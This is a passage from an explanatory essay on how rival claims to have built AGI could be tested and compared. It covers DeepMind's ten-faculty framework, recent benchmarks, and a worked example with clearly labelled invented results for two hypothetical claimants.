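A test of AGI can become circular in the same way. People trust it if it passes the systems that are AGI and fails the rest, but they disagree about which systems those are. OpenAI suspected the test when Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, and Marcus and ARC Prize both warned that Astra's near-perfect score was not proof of AGI. All three had good reasons, but anyone sure that no current system is AGI can dismiss every pass as a sign that the test was too easy, while those sure that one already is can blame every failure on the harness.

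The philosopher Allan Franklin objected that physicists had found independent faults in Weber's work, so they were not simply stuck in a circle over his claim. Weber once reported that his detector and another laboratory's had registered signals at the same moment, but he had mixed up the time zones, and the recordings were about four hours apart. Critics also fed artificial pulses of energy into their own detectors to check that the detectors would respond. Collins replied that a pulse is a good check only if it resembles a real wave closely enough, which was part of the dispute.

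Franklin's point carries over to AGI fairly well. An auditor can show that an answer key is wrong, that a model copied a solution, or that two scores come from different harnesses, without having any opinion about AGI. Named tasks also work like the laser. People don't need a theory of intelligence to see whether a robot has loaded a dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Testers can also check a test of AGI against cases that nobody disputes. When Q-learning matched people on the anytime intelligence test, the researchers could blame the test because everyone already knew that Q-learning was less intelligent than people. This kind of check can eliminate a bad test, but a test that gives sensible results for people and trivial programs may still give misleading results for a language model, which resembles neither.

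In one respect, rival claims to AGI are harder to judge than Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves. Weber and his critics agreed about what a gravitational wave was, and they could use the theory of relativity to estimate roughly how strong one should be. Weber's signals were far too strong, which was itself a reason to doubt them. When the LIGO observatory detected a wave in 2015, physicists could compare its shape with the prediction for two colliding black holes. No comparable theory predicts what a test should show when a system becomes generally intelligent. A panel could escape the regress for a list of tasks, since people can see whether a system has done them. But to use the list to decide whether a system is AGI, the panel would first have to get the rival claimants to accept a definition.

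## What would a shared comparison have to contain?

Rival claimants might accept a common way of testing their systems even if they can't agree on a definition of AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, is the nearest thing to a common method. It sets out which abilities to test, how to test them, and which people to compare a system with, but it doesn't set a pass mark for AGI.

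### Ten faculties and a human sample

The framework divides general intelligence into ten faculties, the last two of which combine the others.

| Faculty | What a system must do |
| --- | --- |
| Perception | Take in images, sound and text |
| Generation | Produce text, speech, movements and computer actions |
| Attention | Focus on what matters and notice unexpected changes |
| Learning | Acquire knowledge and skills through experience, study or instruction |
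| Memory | Keep track of information over time |
| Reasoning | Draw valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Monitor and control its own thinking |
| Executive functions | Plan, hold back impulses and switch between ways of thinking |
| Problem solving | Find effective solutions to problems in particular fields |
| Social cognition | Interpret social situations and respond appropriately |

Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it works, so the list of faculties doesn't require a particular design. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. They admit that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance outside the laboratory.

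Testers first give the system many held-out tasks for each faculty, varied in format and difficulty. An independent third party audits the tasks and the results. A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent all adults who have at least finished upper secondary school (high school in the United States). Finally, testers work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms in each faculty.

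If a system outperforms 130 of 200 people at reasoning, it is at the 65th percentile, with a margin of error of about seven points either way. If it outperforms 13 of 20, the margin is about 21 points. These margins account only for chance in who took part. The system may also do better or worse when it repeats a task, and the tasks may not measure reasoning well.

Burnell and colleagues say only that a system that at least matched the median person in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real-world situations. Kahn took the paper to mean that an AGI must meet that standard. As a threshold for AGI, it would be stricter than it sounds, because most people wouldn't meet it. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. People who are strong in one faculty tend to be strong in others, so the true share would be higher, but still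 well below half.

The team also recommends testing the whole system, since developers often don't disclose its parts or can't separate them. They acknowledge the drawback that a better harness then makes the system count as more intelligent, as if using a calculator made a person more intelligent. Tools can also change what a task measures. For example, a history question tests searching rather than memory if the system can use the internet.

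### What researchers have built since

DeepMind found that existing tests were weakest for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) therefore announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. Outsiders had a month to write tests of those five faculties.

One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, which tests whether a model declines to answer when it is unsure. *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from the winners' company, Eros Innovation, describes trials on eight models but mentions no human participants, so GAUGE may still lack the second stage of DeepMind's protocol. The judging drew complaints. *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on nocode.tech, relays accusations that an AI wrote another winning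 entry but doesn't name the entry.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) covers the same five faculties with 452 questions. The plans for all five tests were publicly registered, a common precaution in psychology against changing the analysis after seeing the results. A sixth test, added during the Kaggle contest, is labelled exploratory.

In November DeepMind released two more tests. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) introduced a set of 544 prompts that measures reliability. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes the prompts as simple, everyday questions that a model has to answer correctly every time.

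The other test, Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA), came from DeepMind and Artificial Analysis. Experts from 83 occupations helped to prepare its 200 tasks, each of which would take a specialist three to eight hours. In one, the system compares the floor plans, sections and elevations of a five-storey building and points out any inconsistencies in the doors and windows. Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 met 56.6% of the hardest requirements on a weighted average, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 54.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 53%. It is mildly reassuring that a competitor's model came first in a test that Google helped to write, although the researchers didn't consider the differences between these scores statistically decisive.

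### A procedure in seven steps

A comparison of rival claims needs a few things that DeepMind's protocol lacks, mainly because the protocol covers how to describe systems but not how to judge claims about them. The last column shows which parts of this procedure come from existing work and which are added here.

| Step | What happens | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Registration | The claimant names the exact system, the definition and the pass mark before seeing any tasks | Addition, modelled on *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* |
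| 2. Tasks | Several independent groups, including rivals, write held-out tasks | Burnell and colleagues; the role for rivals is an addition |
| 3. Two set-ups | Each system runs in a common set-up and in its developer's own | ARC Prize |
| 4. People | Human participants get the same instructions and tools | Burnell and colleagues |
| 5. Cost | Testers report money, time and reasoning effort | ARC Prize |
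| 6. Critics' period | Outsiders search for failures | Addition, modelled on the contest for Humanity's First Exam |
| 7. Result | Testers publish a profile with its uncertainty, and give a verdict only under a named definition | Burnell and colleagues for the profile; the rule about verdicts is an addition |

### Two claimants take the test

Suppose the imaginary software company and robotics laboratory introduced earlier both agree to this procedure. The company says its language-model agent does most paid office work as well as the median employee. The laboratory says its robot learns any new skill with as little practice as an adult needs. All the results below are invented.

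The company registers the model version, office software and effort setting. The agent meets the company's pass mark if graders rate more than half of its work at least as good as a median employee's.

Registration is harder for the laboratory. It decides that "as little practice as an adult needs" means no more attempts than the median adult. But a typical adult beats the median on only about half of all skills, so a robot that had to match the median on every machine would need to be better than nearly everyone. The laboratory therefore registers two conditions. The robot must match the median adult on more than half of the machines, and it must be able to learn every kind of machine that most adults can learn.

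The company, the laboratory and two universities each write 60 tasks, half of them office jobs and half unfamiliar machines. Kaggle has tools for writing tests that, as AI Engineer (2026) notes in a summary of a talk, "broaden who can decide what to test". A developer's own tasks don't count towards its own claim. With each system in its developer's set-up, the results are:

| Tasks written by | Agent, office tasks passed | Robot, machines learned |
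| --- | --- | --- |
| The company | 27 of 30 (90%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| The laboratory | 18 of 30 (60%) | 26 of 30 (87%) |
| The universities | 42 of 60 (70%) | 39 of 60 (65%) |
| Everyone except its own developer | 60 of 90 (67%) | 54 of 90 (60%) |

Each system does best on its own developer's tasks and worst on its rival's. Each developer probably wrote tasks that suit its own system, looked for weak points in its rival's, or both. Difficulty alone can't explain the pattern, because each task is scored against how well people did, and people would have found hard tasks hard too. The universities' tasks are the fairest basis for comparing the two systems directly.

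In the common set-up, both systems see the task through the same camera, get the same written instructions and act through the same robotic arm, with a keyboard in reach. On the universities' tasks they score:

| | Agent, common | Robot, common | Agent, own | Robot, own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office tasks (60) | 36 | 2 | 42 | 3 |
| Machines (60) | 9 | 27 | 33 | 39 |

The agent is clearly better at office work in both set-ups. On the machines, the robot's lead of 27 to 9 in the common set-up is too large to be luck, so the robot learns better through the shared arm. When each system uses its own equipment, the robot's lead of 39 to 33 is only ten percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17, so the test can't show which system learns better that way. The testers should also check that the company's software doesn't label the levers for the agent.

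People have to use the shared arm as well. Suppose the median adult needs six attempts to learn to use a machine by hand but 11 through the camera and arm. A robot that needs nine attempts through the arm learns faster than the median adult with the same equipment, but it would look slower if the testers had measured people only by hand.

The agent costs $5 per office task, and the robot costs $80 per machine, mostly because a technician has to reset the machine after each failure. These figures depend on what the testers count. ARC Prize estimates that the energy its human players' brains used would cost 0.067 cents a game as electricity, about 1/19,000 of what it paid them. In MKA, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 performed similarly, but Gemini cost less than a sixth as much per task, according to Spider's Web.

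Critics then get three weeks with both systems, the same length as the public contest for Humanity's First Exam, which, Rojas reports, offers $50,000 in prizes for finding tasks that still defeat leading models. Critics who search hard enough will always find some failures, because even a system that is right 99.9% of the time fails about ten times in 10,000 attempts. They therefore have to describe a type of failure, and the testers write 40 new examples of it and give them to both systems and to people.

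The critics find that the robot learns only three of the 40 machines that must be left alone for a minute between steps, while the median participant learns 34. They also find that the agent catches only 14 of 40 contradictions between two files, while the median employee catches 29.

The testers can now give a verdict on each system under each definition:

| Definition | Agent | Robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
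| The company's: most office work as well as the median employee | Met | Not met |
| The laboratory's: any new skill with as little practice as an adult | Undecided | Not met |

The agent's 67% has a range of 57% to 76%, so even the low end is above half. The company claimed only "most" office work, so the agent's trouble with contradictions doesn't change the verdict, though an accountant would want to know about it.

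The robot's 60% has a range of 50% to 70%, so it is just short of a clear pass on the laboratory's first condition. It fails the second because of the machines that need a pause. The laboratory can't drop the second condition now, but it can register a narrower claim and take new tasks. The agent learned 55% of the universities' machines, with a range of 42% to 68%, so settling whether it meets the first condition would take more machines.

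The comparison doesn't produce an overall winner, because the ranking depends on how much each kind of task counts. In the developers' own set-ups, the agent leads by 62.5% to 35% if office tasks and machines count equally, but the robot leads by 59% to 56.5% if machines count for 90%. The procedure can establish that the agent is better at office work and meets the company's definition, but not that the definition is right.

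### Would it survive contact with developers?

Developers train their systems for any test that matters, and they can learn what to practise from a published procedure. Testers can prevent memorisation by keeping the tasks secret and replacing them after each round. Some of the training would be welcome, since an agent that has practised thousands of kinds of office work may really be better at it.

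This reply works less well for the laboratory. After a few rounds, this type of puzzle would be familiar even if each machine were new. Testers could add a new type of task each time and report its results separately. If a system passes 80% of the usual types and 45% of the new one, it has probably been preparing for the test. ARC Prize does something similar over a longer period by replacing its benchmarks, and it is now considering how to test open-ended innovation. But someone has to keep inventing new types of task, and nobody outside a company can be sure that the company's training data contains nothing similar.

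Testing humans and testing AI can each cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Having 20 people spend an hour on each of the 240 tasks would cost $368,000 at ARC Prize's rate of about $77 an hour. Repeating the 120 machines through the robotic arm would add $184,000. The 12 Astra runs that ARC Prize reported cost about $358,500 in total. Testers can reuse the human results until they retire the tasks, but they have to pay for new runs for every new AI system.

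The costs are much higher for professional work. Having twenty specialists each do 200 tasks of five and a half hours, at $100 an hour, would cost $2.2 million. Testers could use fewer specialists and accept wider margins of error. But no affordable sample seems large enough for a definition that depends on doing a job for months.

Companies might also refuse access. Testers don't need a company's cooperation to test a system that anyone can buy, unless its terms forbid such tests. If a claimant refuses, testers can record its system as "not tested". Developers already accept some outside tests. ARC Prize found that four competing laboratories reported scores on its benchmark when they released models in 2025, and Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) has sections on independent external testing.

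But a safety test doesn't usually give hostile critics three weeks with the system, and it doesn't let a rival write the questions. A robot is also harder to test without permission than a chatbot, because there may be only one, in the laboratory that built it. The procedure can't force a company to submit an unreleased model, such as the one behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. If the company refused, outsiders could only treat a claim about the model as unproven.

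The last objection is that a common standard will favour one design. The white paper *Visual General Intelligence* considers whether systems that learn mainly from images, video and geometry could lead to AGI. Such a system might understand the physical world well and still fail a shared test because it can't read the instructions. The shared robotic arm puts the company's agent at a similar disadvantage.

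Running each system in two set-ups at least reveals the problem, as it did when the agent's score on the machines rose from 9 to 33. Testers can also adjust for some differences in how systems take in information. Language models receive text directly, without seeing the letters. Burnell and colleagues regard this as an easier version of reading, and suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page.

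These adjustments still take human abilities as the standard. Burnell and colleagues point out that AI systems already have some abilities that people lack, such as perceiving their surroundings with laser scanners, and their list doesn't yet include these. Aguilera Briones accepts that no procedure for judging definitions can be neutral in substance. He asks instead for one that applies the same rules to every definition, discloses the values behind those rules, and lets people contest them. These requirements are reasonable for testing systems too, but they wouldn't satisfy a developer whose system does best at something the testers decided not to measure.
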